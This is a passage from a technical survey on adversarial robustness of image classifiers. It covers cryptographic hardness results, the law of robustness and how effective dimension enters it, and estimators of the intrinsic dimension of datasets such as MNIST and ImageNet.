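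The construction needs the Gaussian directions to hide the subspace. If the data varied only within the subspace, a modest number of examples would span it and so reveal it. If the whole construction occupies k coordinates and the remaining n − k are constant, the number of queries is exponential in a power of k, regardless of the total number of pixels. Low-dimensional data therefore reduce the number of queries but do not remove the exponential growth. The proof also gives each spike a slight Gaussian blur, which makes the density positive everywhere and keeps its ratio to the Gaussian density from becoming too large.

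### Cryptographic tasks

The follow-up by Bubeck and colleagues replaced the hidden subspace with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that expands a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. One class consists of random strings of n bits, and the other of the generator's outputs from seeds of n/2 bits. For n = 1,000, only 2^500 of the 2^1000 possible strings are outputs. A random string almost certainly differs from every output in more than 100 places, so a classifier with unlimited time can tolerate 50 flipped bits. An efficient classifier does no better than chance. If the generator has a secret key that can be used to recognize its outputs, an efficient classifier exists, but a learner cannot find it.

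Degwekar and colleagues noticed a weakness in the version with a key. The efficient classifier has to try every combination of flipped bits, which is feasible only for a small, fixed number of flips. They repaired this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a decoder can recover a message after many flips. Their construction has four parts:

- A secret key defines a function F that gives one bit for each string x. Without the key, nobody can efficiently predict F(x).
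- An example of one class encodes x together with F(x), and an example of the other class encodes x together with the opposite bit.
- One extra bit, outside the code, states the label. An ordinary classifier reads it, and an attacker erases it.
- A classifier that knows the key decodes the string and checks the bit. It tolerates flips in one eighth of the string. An efficient learner without the key can do no better than guess.

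If F is instead a function that no efficient algorithm can compute on average, even with advance preparation, no efficient robust classifier exists.

Bit strings have no volume, but another of the group's tasks has the discrete equivalent of low dimension. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code that maps b bits to 8b bits, and the other consists of codewords with every bit flipped. Under arithmetic modulo 2, the codewords form a subspace of dimension b and codimension 7b. Ordinary classification is easy, and a learner can generate new examples of both classes. When an attacker flips bits at random, the strings leave the subspace, and classifying them becomes a standard problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

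The objection about full dimension therefore does not apply to the cryptographic results, where redundancy allows a robust classifier to exist. The difficulty of learning in these results depends on the number of free bits. If x had only 30 bits, a learner could tabulate all roughly one billion values of F. The number of free bits is different from the dimension k of a manifold. A sufficiently long and winding curve, which has k = 1, can pass through any finite set of points, including every codeword. A small k limits the difficulty of learning only if the manifold is also reasonably short and smooth.

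### Data in a k-dimensional subspace

The effect of dimension is easiest to see when the learner already knows the distribution. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) found the best robust classifiers for Gaussian classes. For two classes with the same spherical noise, the best decision boundary against ℓ2 attacks is a hyperplane perpendicular to the line between the class centres. The proof uses the exact form of Gaussian isoperimetry.

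If the classes are equally common, the same cut minimizes both the ordinary and the robust error. If one class is more common, no single cut minimizes both, and more data or computation cannot change this. For example, suppose the centres lie at −2 and +2 along a line, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the class at −2 makes up 80% of the data. The cut with the lowest ordinary error is at 0.35, where the ordinary error is 1.7% and the robust error for ε = 1 is 12.3%. Moving the cut to 0.69 lowers the robust error to its minimum of 11.2% but raises the ordinary error to 2.2%.

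This calculation depends only on the distance between the centres, the noise level, the class proportions and ε, not on the number of dimensions. Dobriban and colleagues extended their analysis to data with low-dimensional structure. Suppose the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space and the attacker is ℓ2-bounded. A classifier can first project each input onto the subspace, which removes the off-manifold part of the perturbation without lengthening the rest. Since the attacker can also choose to stay in the subspace, the best robust error in n dimensions is the same as in k dimensions with the same ε.

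### Latent variables and the scale of the data

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, asked when the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy disappears. In their model, k hidden numbers z determine all n pixels:

x = φ(Wz).

Here W is an n × k matrix, and φ is applied to each pixel separately and has a slope of at least some positive constant. The hidden variables follow either a mixture of two Gaussians centred at μ and −μ, or a single Gaussian, in which case the probability of a label depends on a weighted sum of the hidden variables.

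The main condition requires s, the smallest factor by which W stretches any hidden direction, to grow without limit as n increases, at a rate that depends on ε and the norm. Under this condition, the robust error of the classifier with the lowest ordinary error approaches the lowest possible robust error.

The reason is clearest for ℓ2 attacks when φ leaves the pixels unchanged. The classifier recovers z from x, and a perturbation of size ε changes the recovered z by at most ε/s. For two equally common Gaussian classes, the robust error is therefore at most

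Φ(−‖μ‖ + ε/s).

As ε/s shrinks, this approaches the ordinary error, Φ(−‖μ‖).

The condition depends on scale as well as dimension, since multiplying every pixel value by 100 also multiplies s by 100. Dimension matters once the pixels have a limited range. If the noise variance averages at most 1 per pixel, s can be at most √(n/k). The table applies the formula to 3,072 pixels, an ordinary error of 1% and an ℓ2 perturbation of 5, with s at its maximum.

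| Intrinsic dimension k | Stretch s | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 17.5 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 5.5 | 7.7% |
| 3,072 | 1.0 | 99.6% |

The benefit holds only for suitable classifiers. Javanmard and Mehrabi also constructed a classifier whose ordinary and robust errors differ by a fixed amount, however large n becomes. They showed that a form of adversarial training, which fits a classifier to perturbed training data, can find a good solution without information about the manifold.

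They tested this on digits by fitting a mixture of low-rank Gaussians to MNIST and generating new images from it, which let them calculate the best ordinary classifier for those images exactly. The gap between this classifier's two errors vanished as the ratio of n to the rank increased. This confirms the theory on digit-like images, but the images came from a model with the low-dimensional structure built in.

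### Why ℓ∞ results depend on orientation

The allowed ℓ2 perturbations form a ball, so rotating the data makes no difference to the attacker. The allowed ℓ∞ perturbations form a cube, whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as its faces.

Suppose that the data vary along a single line in a space of 3,072 pixels, with the two class centres each at ℓ2 distance 1 from their midpoint. If the line follows one pixel, an attacker needs an ε of 1 to move a centre to the midpoint. If the line changes all pixels equally, an ε of 0.018 is enough, because 3,072 changes of that size combine to an ℓ2 distance of 1. Both datasets have k = 1 and the same ℓ2 separation.

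For this reason, the rate at which s must grow depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ perturbation of ε can have an ℓ2 length of ε√n, so s must grow faster than ε√n to guarantee that the attack becomes harmless in every orientation. With the pixel noise limited as before, s is at most √(n/k), and the attack can shift the recovered z by as much as ε√k. Low dimension still helps, since the shift can reach ε√n for full-dimensional data. But adding pixels while k stays fixed gives further protection only against an ℓ2 attack of fixed size, not against the ℓ∞ attack.

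### The size of the network

A robust classifier may also be too complicated for a network of practical size. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied how large a network must be when the classes are separated by a fixed distance, as they often are in real image datasets. A network needs at most roughly on the order of N·n weights to classify N training points robustly, but robustness on new data can require a number exponential in n, even for some pairs of classes that a hyperplane separates perfectly, and even for arbitrarily small perturbations.

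A counting argument shows how the required network size can grow exponentially with dimension. The unit cube in n dimensions has 2^n corners, each at least 1 away from the others. If each corner may belong to either class, a network architecture must be able to produce every possible labelling of the corners. Its VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, must therefore be at least 2^n. For ordinary networks, the VC dimension grows only polynomially with the number of weights, so the number of weights must be exponential in n. This argument concerns the hardest labellings, and photographs may have much simpler ones.

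For data on a k-dimensional manifold, Li and colleagues proved that a network whose number of weights is exponential in k is enough for robust classification, and that some tasks require that many. A cube in 3,072 dimensions has about 10^925 corners, while one in 30 dimensions has about one billion, so the reduction in network size can be enormous. The required size still depends heavily on how close the classes are. If points of opposite classes can be 0.1 apart instead of 1, a 30-dimensional cube has room for about 10^31 of them, and a network that had to handle every labelling of those points would again be impossibly large.

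## The law of robustness and the dimension it refers to

Li and colleagues showed that roughly N·n parameters are enough to classify N training points robustly. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved a partial converse: a model that memorizes noisy labels needs about that many parameters to stay smooth. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, N·n is almost three trillion if n is the number of pixel values, but less than one billion if n is an estimate of the intrinsic dimension.

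### What the theorem states

The Lipschitz constant of a function f, written Lip(f), is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the ℓ2 length of the change in its input. Suppose a classifier labels images by the sign of a score f, and one image scores +1. If Lip(f) = 10, no perturbation shorter than 0.1 can reduce that score to zero. If the Lipschitz constant is small, every image whose score is far from zero is therefore robust to small perturbations. But a large constant does not mean that most images are vulnerable, because it measures only the steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy data even though its average squared slope is exponentially small.

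Label noise is the part of a label that the input does not determine. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are inaccurate or mislabelled. If the labels are +1 and −1 and a random 3.3% of them are flipped, their variance given the input is σ² = 4 · 0.033 · 0.967 ≈ 0.13. The best possible prediction from the input alone has a mean squared error of σ². A model with a lower training error, say σ² − β, must have memorized some of the noise.

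The theorem covers all functions that a model with p parameters can represent. With high probability over the training data, every one of them with a training error of at most σ² − β satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

Lip(f) ≥ (β/σ) · √(N·n/p).

For fixed β and σ, a model with about one parameter per example therefore has a Lipschitz constant of order √n or more. Keeping the constant bounded as n grows requires about n parameters per example.

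The law depends on the noise, because without it a small model might contain a smooth classifier that is right everywhere. The law also doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

The parameters must also be limited in size, because a single unlimited number could encode a list of all the functions needed. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with enormous weights that breaks the law. For two-layer networks with ReLU or any other continuous piecewise-linear activation, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law without this restriction, up to one logarithmic factor.

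### Where the dimension enters the proof

The remaining assumption is isoperimetry, in the form of a limit on how much smooth functions vary. For every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, and every t, the data must satisfy

Pr[ |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 · exp(−n·t²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant that belongs to the distribution. A Gaussian with variance 1/n in each of n directions, whose points typically have length 1, satisfies this with c = 1. For n = 3,072 and L = 1, the function differs from its average by 0.1 or more on fewer than one input in two million. For a Gaussian of the same overall size in 26 dimensions, the same guarantee applies only to differences of about 1.1.

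The proof is simplest when the labels are random signs and f has to match them exactly. At least one of +1 and −1 differs from the average of f by 1 or more. By isoperimetry, f takes that value at a random input with probability at most 2·exp(−n/(2cL²)). About half of the N examples have that value as their label, and the examples are independent, so the probability that f fits them all is at most about exp(−N·n/(4cL²)).

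This bound applies to one function chosen before the labels are drawn, but a learner chooses among many. With M functions available, the probability that at least one fits is at most M times as large, so a fit is unlikely unless ln M is at least about N·n/(4cL²). A model with p parameters has infinitely many settings, but rounding each parameter to a fine grid barely changes the function and leaves a finite list of M functions, where ln M is p times a logarithmic factor. Substituting this value for ln M and solving for L gives the law. For real labels, which are only partly random, Bubeck and Sellke show that a training error below σ² implies that f correlates with the noise, and they bound that correlation in the same way.

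Bubeck and Sellke show by construction that the rate is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost surely at least 1 apart if their number grows only polynomially with n. Placing a smooth bump of the right sign around each training point gives a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n, and recording the centres takes about N·n parameters. To save parameters, one can first project the data onto a fixed subspace of dimension p/N. This shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(N·n/p), so the bumps must be steeper by the same factor.

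### Replacing pixels with an effective dimension

The dimension n appears in the proof only through the ratio n/c in the isoperimetry condition. If the data are spread evenly over a unit sphere of dimension k, then c is about n/k, so the ratio is about k however many pixels the images have, and the law becomes √(N·k/p). The ratio can therefore serve as an effective dimension. It does not depend on whether the data have full-dimensional support, because adding slight noise to every pixel would create such support but hardly change n/c.

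Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for real images with an effective dimension well below the pixel count. They prove this kind of result for k-dimensional manifolds whose Ricci curvature is everywhere at least of order k. Ricci curvature is positive where shortest paths that start out side by side tend to draw together, as on a sphere, and zero on a flat sheet. A k-dimensional unit sphere has Ricci curvature k − 1, so it meets the condition. Bubeck and Sellke did not check whether sets of photographs meet it.

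The theorem also allows mixtures of isoperimetric distributions if the number of components is small compared with N. This matters because well-separated classes are not isoperimetric as a whole, but a smooth function still has to vary within each class to fit the noise.

The effective dimension can differ from the number of directions in which the data vary. Bubeck and Sellke caution that a k-dimensional sphere of radius r < 1 has an effective dimension of k/r². Its points are r times as far apart as those on a sphere of radius 1, so a function must be 1/r times as steep to give them the same labels. For example, a 40-dimensional sphere of radius 0.2 has an effective dimension of 1,000.

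Unequal spread instead lowers the effective dimension, n/c. For a Gaussian with total variance 1, n/c is 1 divided by the variance in the widest direction. If that direction accounts for a tenth of the variance, the effective dimension is 10, even if the data also vary in 3,000 other directions. An estimate of k, which counts directions, can therefore replace n only if the data are also known to have the right size and shape.

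### The estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the sizes of networks trained for robustness, in a discussion they call highly speculative. For MNIST they used experiments by Madry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. The table shows the number of training images multiplied by different choices of dimension. The dimensions 10 and 40 are rounded from published estimates that Bubeck and Sellke cite.

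| Dataset | Dimension | Predicted parameters | Parameters of robustly trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 784 (pixel count) | 4.7 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^5 to 3 × 10^6 |
| | 15 to 150 (range used by Bubeck and Sellke) | 10^6 to 10^7 | |
| | about 10 (estimate) | 6 × 10^5 | |
| ImageNet, 1.4 × 10^7 images | 2 × 10^5 (pixel count) | 2.8 × 10^12 | 10^8 to 10^9 |
| | about 700 to 7,000 (implied by Bubeck and Sellke) | 10^10 to 10^11 | |
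| | about 40 (estimate) | 5.6 × 10^8 | |

With MNIST's pixel count as the dimension, the law predicts about 16 times as many parameters as the three-million-parameter network had. With an effective dimension between 10 and 150, the prediction is close to the experiments. This is weak support for the law, because the range is wide and the experiments tested robustness to ℓ∞ attacks on new images, whereas the theorem concerns training error and ℓ2 smoothness.

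The choice of dimension matters more on ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count, and so raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist because networks were too small by a similar factor. With an effective dimension of 40, an estimate they also cite, the predicted number of parameters falls within the range of networks that already existed, so network size would no longer explain the lack of robust models. The radius effect could restore that explanation by raising the effective dimension. Raising it from 40 to between 700 and 7,000 would require the components of the data to have a radius between about 0.24 and 0.08, relative to a reference sphere of radius 1. Determining the prediction for ImageNet therefore requires measuring both the radius and the dimension of the components.

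These estimates also leave out the constants in the theorem. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version with explicit constants:

Lip(f) ≥ (β/512) · √(N·n/(c·Q)).

Here Q measures the complexity of the model and is at least 3.9 times the number of parameters. For MNIST with the full pixel count, c = 1, and the most favourable case for the bound (pure-noise labels and β = 1), the bound exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 50 parameters. The proof does not optimize the constants, so the true threshold may be far higher. But the predictions of millions or billions of parameters are based on the form of the law and have not been proved for datasets of this size.

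### Without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues dropped the isoperimetry assumption and required only that the data lie in a ball of radius 1. On such a set, a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot vary by more than 2L, which gives a concentration bound for any distribution, but one without n in the exponent. The resulting law is

Lip(f) ≥ β · √(N/p),

up to constants and logarithms. It holds for any norm, but it is weaker than the isoperimetric law by a factor of √n, about 55 for CIFAR-10.

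Wu and colleagues infer that about one parameter per example may be enough for a smooth fit. They note that a model with a million parameters, or 20 per image, can robustly fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, whereas the pixel count would require 3,072 per image. But the isoperimetric law with an effective dimension of about 20 also predicts this, so the observation does not favour either law. A weaker lower bound also does not show that a smooth fit with so few parameters exists.

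Without isoperimetry, the law never forces the Lipschitz constant to grow with the dimension. Wu and colleagues showed that fitting below the noise level takes at least about N·β² parameters, whether or not the function is smooth. In Peter's explicit version, such a fit is very unlikely unless Q exceeds N·β²/1,024. With that many parameters, the bound β·√(N/p) is at most of order one, apart from logarithms.

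A second theorem by Wu and colleagues places no limit on the number of parameters:

Lip(f) ≥ β · N^(1/n),

up to a constant. When there are enough points in a bounded space, many of them have close neighbours with different noise in their labels, and any function that fits the noise must change quickly between them. For MNIST and n = 784, N^(1/n) is 1.01, so the theorem has no practical effect.

Low-dimensional data make this second bound stronger. The argument depends on how many small balls are needed to cover the data, so k can replace n when the data lie on a reasonably compact manifold. For 60,000 points, N^(1/k) is about 3 when k = 10 and about 245 when k = 2. A smaller dimension reduces the number of parameters the first law requires, but it also crowds the points together, and adding parameters does not reduce the crowding. When a dataset is very large for its dimension, Wu and colleagues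 suggest padding the inputs with extra coordinates. Constant coordinates would not help, because they leave all distances unchanged.

### Log-concave, mixed and dependent data

Peter relaxed four assumptions of the original law: the strength of the concentration, the uniformity of the mixture components, the single output and the independence of the examples.

The first extension replaces the Gaussian-type tail in the isoperimetry condition with a slower, exponential one. It covers log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm, such as the uniform distribution on any convex body. If their variance is at most of order 1/n in every direction, the lower bound loses only a factor of √(log n). But the theorem requires Q to be at most 61·N, which excludes any model with more than about 16 parameters per example. Peter proved that some such limit is unavoidable, but did not prove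 that it must be this low.

This robustness theorem explicitly assumes that the distribution has full-dimensional support, so it does not cover data on a curved manifold. Even without that assumption, the theorem would exclude such data, because it also requires the distribution to be log-concave, and log-concave distributions have convex support.

The other extensions can apply to manifolds. For mixtures, Peter replaced the largest value of c among the components with the weighted average. This replaces the smallest effective dimension with the harmonic mean. If half of the images come from components of effective dimension 10 and half from components of effective dimension 40, the law holds with an effective dimension of 16 instead of 10. For models with several outputs, the rate is unchanged if one adds up the squared Lipschitz constants of the outputs. The rate is also unchanged for inputs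 that form a Markov chain, in which each example depends on the one before, but slow mixing raises the number of examples required.

Peter notes that all the general theorems, including the one for exponential tails, remain valid on any space with a distance and a probability distribution if n is replaced by an effective dimension. This includes manifolds, but the effective dimension is then one of the theorems' assumptions. Applying the law to photographs would first require showing how strongly smooth functions concentrate on them, which cannot be determined from an estimate of k alone.

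## How the dimension of a dataset is estimated

The number of pixels in an image gives n directly, but researchers have to infer k from a finite sample of images. Most methods use the variance along different directions, the distances between neighbouring points, or a trained diffusion model. The methods agree on simple shapes, but their estimates for images of the handwritten digit 1 range from about 8 to about 85.

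### Principal components and the participation ratio

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variance as possible. The eigenvalues λ of the data's covariance matrix are the variances along those directions. If the data fill a flat k-dimensional subspace, exactly k eigenvalues are positive. Real data rarely have eigenvalues of exactly zero, so an analyst needs a rule for which ones to count. The participation ratio does without a cut-off:

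(Σλ)² / Σλ².

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the participation ratio ranges from 1, when all the variance lies in one direction, to n, the number of dimensions, when every direction has the same variance. For example, covariance eigenvalues of 4, 4 and 1 give (4 + 4 + 1)²/(4² + 4² + 1²) = 81/33, or about 2.5.

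The participation ratio can differ greatly from both k and the effective dimension in the law of robustness. For example, the Gaussian with a tenth of its variance in one direction has an effective dimension of 10. If the rest of the variance is split equally among 3,000 other directions, its participation ratio is about 97 and k is 3,001.

PCA counts the directions that the whole dataset spans, and a curved set can span many more than k. A circle has k = 1 but spans a plane, so its participation ratio is 2. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, used a more extreme example, a "spaghetti line" in 100 dimensions with the points

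(sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t).

The number t determines every point, so k = 1. But over a full cycle of t, the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance ½, so all 100 eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are equal and the participation ratio is 100. A probabilistic version of PCA gave an estimate of 98.

Local PCA reduces this problem by analysing each point together with its nearest neighbours, where the manifold is closer to flat. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) tested a common rule that counts the eigenvalues above 5% of the largest at each point and averages the counts over all points. For this to work, the neighbourhoods must be small compared with the manifold's bends. The last coordinate of the spaghetti line completes a cycle in a hundredth of the range of t, and local PCA still estimated the line's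 dimension as 32 rather than 1.

### Maximum likelihood from neighbour distances

Levina and Bickel introduced a maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) of dimension in 2004. It uses the fact that the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius r is proportional to r^k. If the data are locally flat and evenly spread, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the expected number of neighbours by 2 on a curve, 4 on a sheet and 1,024 on a ten-dimensional manifold.

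Let T_j be the distance from a point x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and let m be the number of neighbours used. The m − 1 closer neighbours are spread evenly through the ball of radius T_m, and for such points the average of ln(T_m/T_j) is 1/k. Inverting the observed average gives the local estimate

k̂(x) = [ (1/(m − 1)) · Σ ln(T_m/T_j) ]⁻¹,

where j runs from 1 to m − 1.

Levina and Bickel averaged these local estimates over the dataset. MacKay and Ghahramani proposed averaging the inverses of the estimates and then inverting the result. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) adopted this correction in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. For local estimates of 5 and 20, the plain average is 12.5 and the corrected one is 8. The correction helps because the inverse of a noisy average tends to be too large, especially when m is small.

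### The ratio of two distances

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduces the TwoNN estimator, which uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. The data therefore need to be flat and evenly spread only over that short range.

Let μ = r₂/r₁. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ratio μ exceeds a number u when that neighbour lies in the inner ball of radius r₂/u, which has a share u^(−k) of the volume. Hence

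Pr[μ > u] = u^(−k),

however densely the points are packed. If F(μ) is the share of points whose ratio is at most μ, taking logarithms gives

−ln(1 − F(μ)) = k · ln μ.

Plotting the left side against ln μ should therefore produce a straight line through the origin with slope k.

For example, suppose five points have the ratios 1.10, 1.15, 1.30, 1.70 and 2.60. In sorted order, their F values are 1/5, 2/5 and so on. We drop the largest ratio because its F is 1, which would require taking the logarithm of zero. Facco and colleagues discard the largest 10% of ratios because a few extreme values can dominate the fit.

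| Ratio μ | F(μ) | ln μ | −ln(1 − F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.223 |
| 1.15 | 0.4 | 0.140 | 0.511 |
| 1.30 | 0.6 | 0.262 | 0.916 |
| 1.70 | 0.8 | 0.531 | 1.609 |

The least-squares slope is the sum of the products of the last two columns divided by the sum of the squares of ln μ, or 1.187/0.379 ≈ 3.1. A shortcut in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) uses only the median ratio, where F = 0.5, and gives ln 2/ln 1.30 ≈ 2.6. Five points are too few for either estimate to be reliable.

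The median ratio is 2^(1/k), which is 1.26 for k = 3, 1.027 for k = 26 and 1.007 for k = 100. In high dimensions, the two neighbours are almost equally far away, so a small change in the distances can greatly change the estimate.

With samples of 2,500 points, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 13.9 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet. Discarding the largest ratios hardly changed either estimate, but for a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, discarding the top 10% raised the estimate from 6 to 22.

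### Reading the dimension from a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise. In the process, it learns the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. The score points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Just off a manifold, that direction leads almost straight back to it, as Stanczuk and colleagues proved for the limit of small noise. Their estimator uses this in four steps:

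1. Take an image and make 4n copies of it, adding a little independent Gaussian noise to each.
2. Compute the score at each copy. The resulting vectors are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, and together they span the n − k off-manifold directions.
3. Put the vectors in a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend in each of n perpendicular directions. About n − k values are large, and the other k are close to zero.
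4. Find the largest drop between consecutive singular values. If it follows the i-th value, the estimate is n − i.

For a wire in a room, the scores point across the wire in two independent directions, so the estimated dimension is 3 − 2 = 1. The method also gave 1 for the spaghetti line. Stanczuk and colleagues repeat the procedure for several images and take the largest estimate.

Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, proposed another diffusion-based estimator, FLIPD. It uses the rate at which the density changes with the noise level σ. Near a k-dimensional manifold, the density p_σ is roughly proportional to σ^(−(n − k)) when σ is small, which gives

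k ≈ n + d ln p_σ(x) / d ln σ.

The diffusion model supplies the derivative. The choice of noise level σ can greatly affect the error. In a test on a mixture of 10-, 80- and 200-dimensional components in 800 dimensions, the average error was about 40 at one fixed noise level and 14 when an algorithm chose the level. For a single 90-dimensional component in 100 dimensions, it was about 0.5 either way.

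A diffusion model can also memorize its training images, which can lower the estimated dimension. *Losing dimensions* (2024) describes a network trained on a flat manifold that recovered the true dimension when it had enough data. In another run, the estimate matched the true dimension at first, then fell as the network began to memorize. If a network reproduced only its training images, its outputs would be isolated points, which have dimension zero.

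### Sample size, noise and the choice of distance

Distances between neighbours shrink only in proportion to N^(−1/k). Halving them requires about a thousand times as much data when k = 10 and a billion times as much when k = 30. If the neighbours are too far away, a ball that contains them extends past the edge of the data or takes in curved parts of the manifold. The number of points in the ball then grows more slowly than r^k, and the estimate is too low. Salvatore and colleagues note that TwoNN underestimates k unless N is exponential in k, and treat its results as lower bounds.

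Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux measured this effect on a 20-dimensional sphere. With 500 evenly spread points, TwoNN estimated the dimension at 15.9 and the MLE at 13.5. With 2,000 points, the estimates rose to 16.7 and 15.1. Uneven sampling had a larger effect. When most of the 500 points came from a small part of the sphere, the estimates fell to 5.7 for TwoNN and 4.8 for the MLE.

In theory, dimension can be much easier to estimate than these results suggest. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux cite a theorem by Kim and colleagues showing that the best possible estimator's worst-case probability of error falls exponentially with N. But the theorem assumes noiseless data and bounded curvature and density, and it does not imply that any estimator in use performs this well.

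Noise usually raises the estimate, and more data can raise it further. In the same survey, TwoNN correctly gave 1.00 for a helix in three dimensions. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate raised the estimate to 2.8 with 500 points and 3.0 with 2,000. As the sample grows, nearest neighbours get closer together until the noise accounts for most of the distance between them.

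Facco and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate on random subsets of different sizes. Neighbours are farther apart in a smaller subset, so the estimate reflects the dimension at a larger scale. If the estimate stays level over a range of sizes, they take that value as the number of important directions. For 1,032 images of a handwritten 2, the estimate levelled off at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images and was higher for the full set. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours, which also lets an analyst vary the scale and makes the estimate less sensitive to noise.

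The number of neighbours creates a similar trade-off for local PCA and the MLE. A small neighbourhood may contain mostly noise, but a large one is more curved. Increasing the neighbourhood from 5 to 750 points on a five-dimensional sphere raised the local PCA estimate and lowered the MLE. On generated photographs, however, Pope and colleagues found that the MLE rose as they increased m from 3 to about 10.

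The estimate also depends on the distance measure. Smoothly changing the coordinates leaves k unchanged, but it can change which points are neighbours in a finite sample. Facco and colleagues obtained about 9.5 and 8.5 for the same simulated movements of an RNA molecule under two common distance measures. The participation ratio is more sensitive to such changes. For three independent coordinates with equal variance it is 3, but multiplying one coordinate by 10 reduces it to 1.04.

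### Checks on generated images

Researchers can test an estimator on images from a generator whose number of inputs they control. Pope and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture of 128 × 128 pixels in three colours. They set most of the inputs to zero and varied the rest. The generator's operations cannot increase dimension, so the number of varying inputs is an upper limit on k. The table shows the MLE for 10,000 generated pictures of basenji dogs.

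| Varying inputs | Estimate, m = 5 | Estimate, m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 15.7 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

The estimates follow the number of inputs up to about 16, though some exceed that number, which is the upper limit on the dimension, and so must be wrong. They then level off near 30. An estimate of about 30 from 10,000 images is therefore compatible with 128 varying inputs.

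This check is also imperfect because the generator may not use every input. Estimates for pictures of coffee generated from ten inputs stayed below ten. Pope and colleagues inferred that the pictures had fewer than ten dimensions, but underestimation would produce the same result. They also found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension of basenji pictures generated from ten inputs, though it performs well on simpler shapes.

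Stanczuk and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about unused inputs by drawing squares or blurred blobs in ways that fixed k exactly. For k = 10, the MLE gave between 8 and 9 and the diffusion method gave 11 or 12. For k = 100, the MLE gave between 34 and 40, while the diffusion method gave 100 for squares and 98 for blobs.

In another test, Pope and colleagues added random noise with 2,560 independent components to CIFAR-10 photographs. The MLE with m = 5 gave an estimate of 197, less than a tenth of the true dimension. The estimates still rose steadily with the amount of noise, so they can rank datasets correctly even when their values are far too low.

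### Nine estimates for the digit 1

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux applied seven methods to 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1. For an eighth method, DanCo, they quoted an earlier result because their own runs on real data often gave values close to n. The table also includes the diffusion estimate by Stanczuk and colleagues.

| Method | What it uses | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TLE | Distances between pairs of points within a neighbourhood | 7.9 |
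| MADA | Distances to a nearer and a farther neighbour | 8.7 |
| MLE | Distances to the m nearest neighbours | 9.0 |
| Wasserstein | How fast random samples become alike as they grow | 9.5 |
| DanCo | Distances and angles, compared with simulated data | 10.0 |
| TwoNN | Ratio of the two nearest distances | 13.0 |
| Local PCA | Variances within a neighbourhood | 15.4 |
| Diffusion model | Directions of the score | 66 |
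| CA-PCA | Local PCA with a correction for curvature | 84.7 |

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux regard 8 to 11 as the expected range, but this range is itself based on earlier estimates. CA-PCA was among the best methods on their artificial shapes, and they attribute its high result here to many small eigenvalues adding up.

The diffusion estimate makes the high values harder to dismiss, although it is the largest of several local estimates, while most of the other methods average theirs. Too little data alone seems unlikely to lower the estimate from 66 to 9, since the MLE still gave about 35 for an evenly sampled 50-dimensional sphere. Uneven sampling could, because it lowered the estimate for the 20-dimensional sphere to about 5.

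The low and high estimates may also describe different scales. Handwritten 1s differ a lot in slant and thickness, but much less in the exact brightness of pixels along their edges. Methods based on neighbours respond mainly to the large differences, whereas a diffusion model at low noise can also detect small ones. A direction matters little for robustness if the data vary along it by much less than ε.

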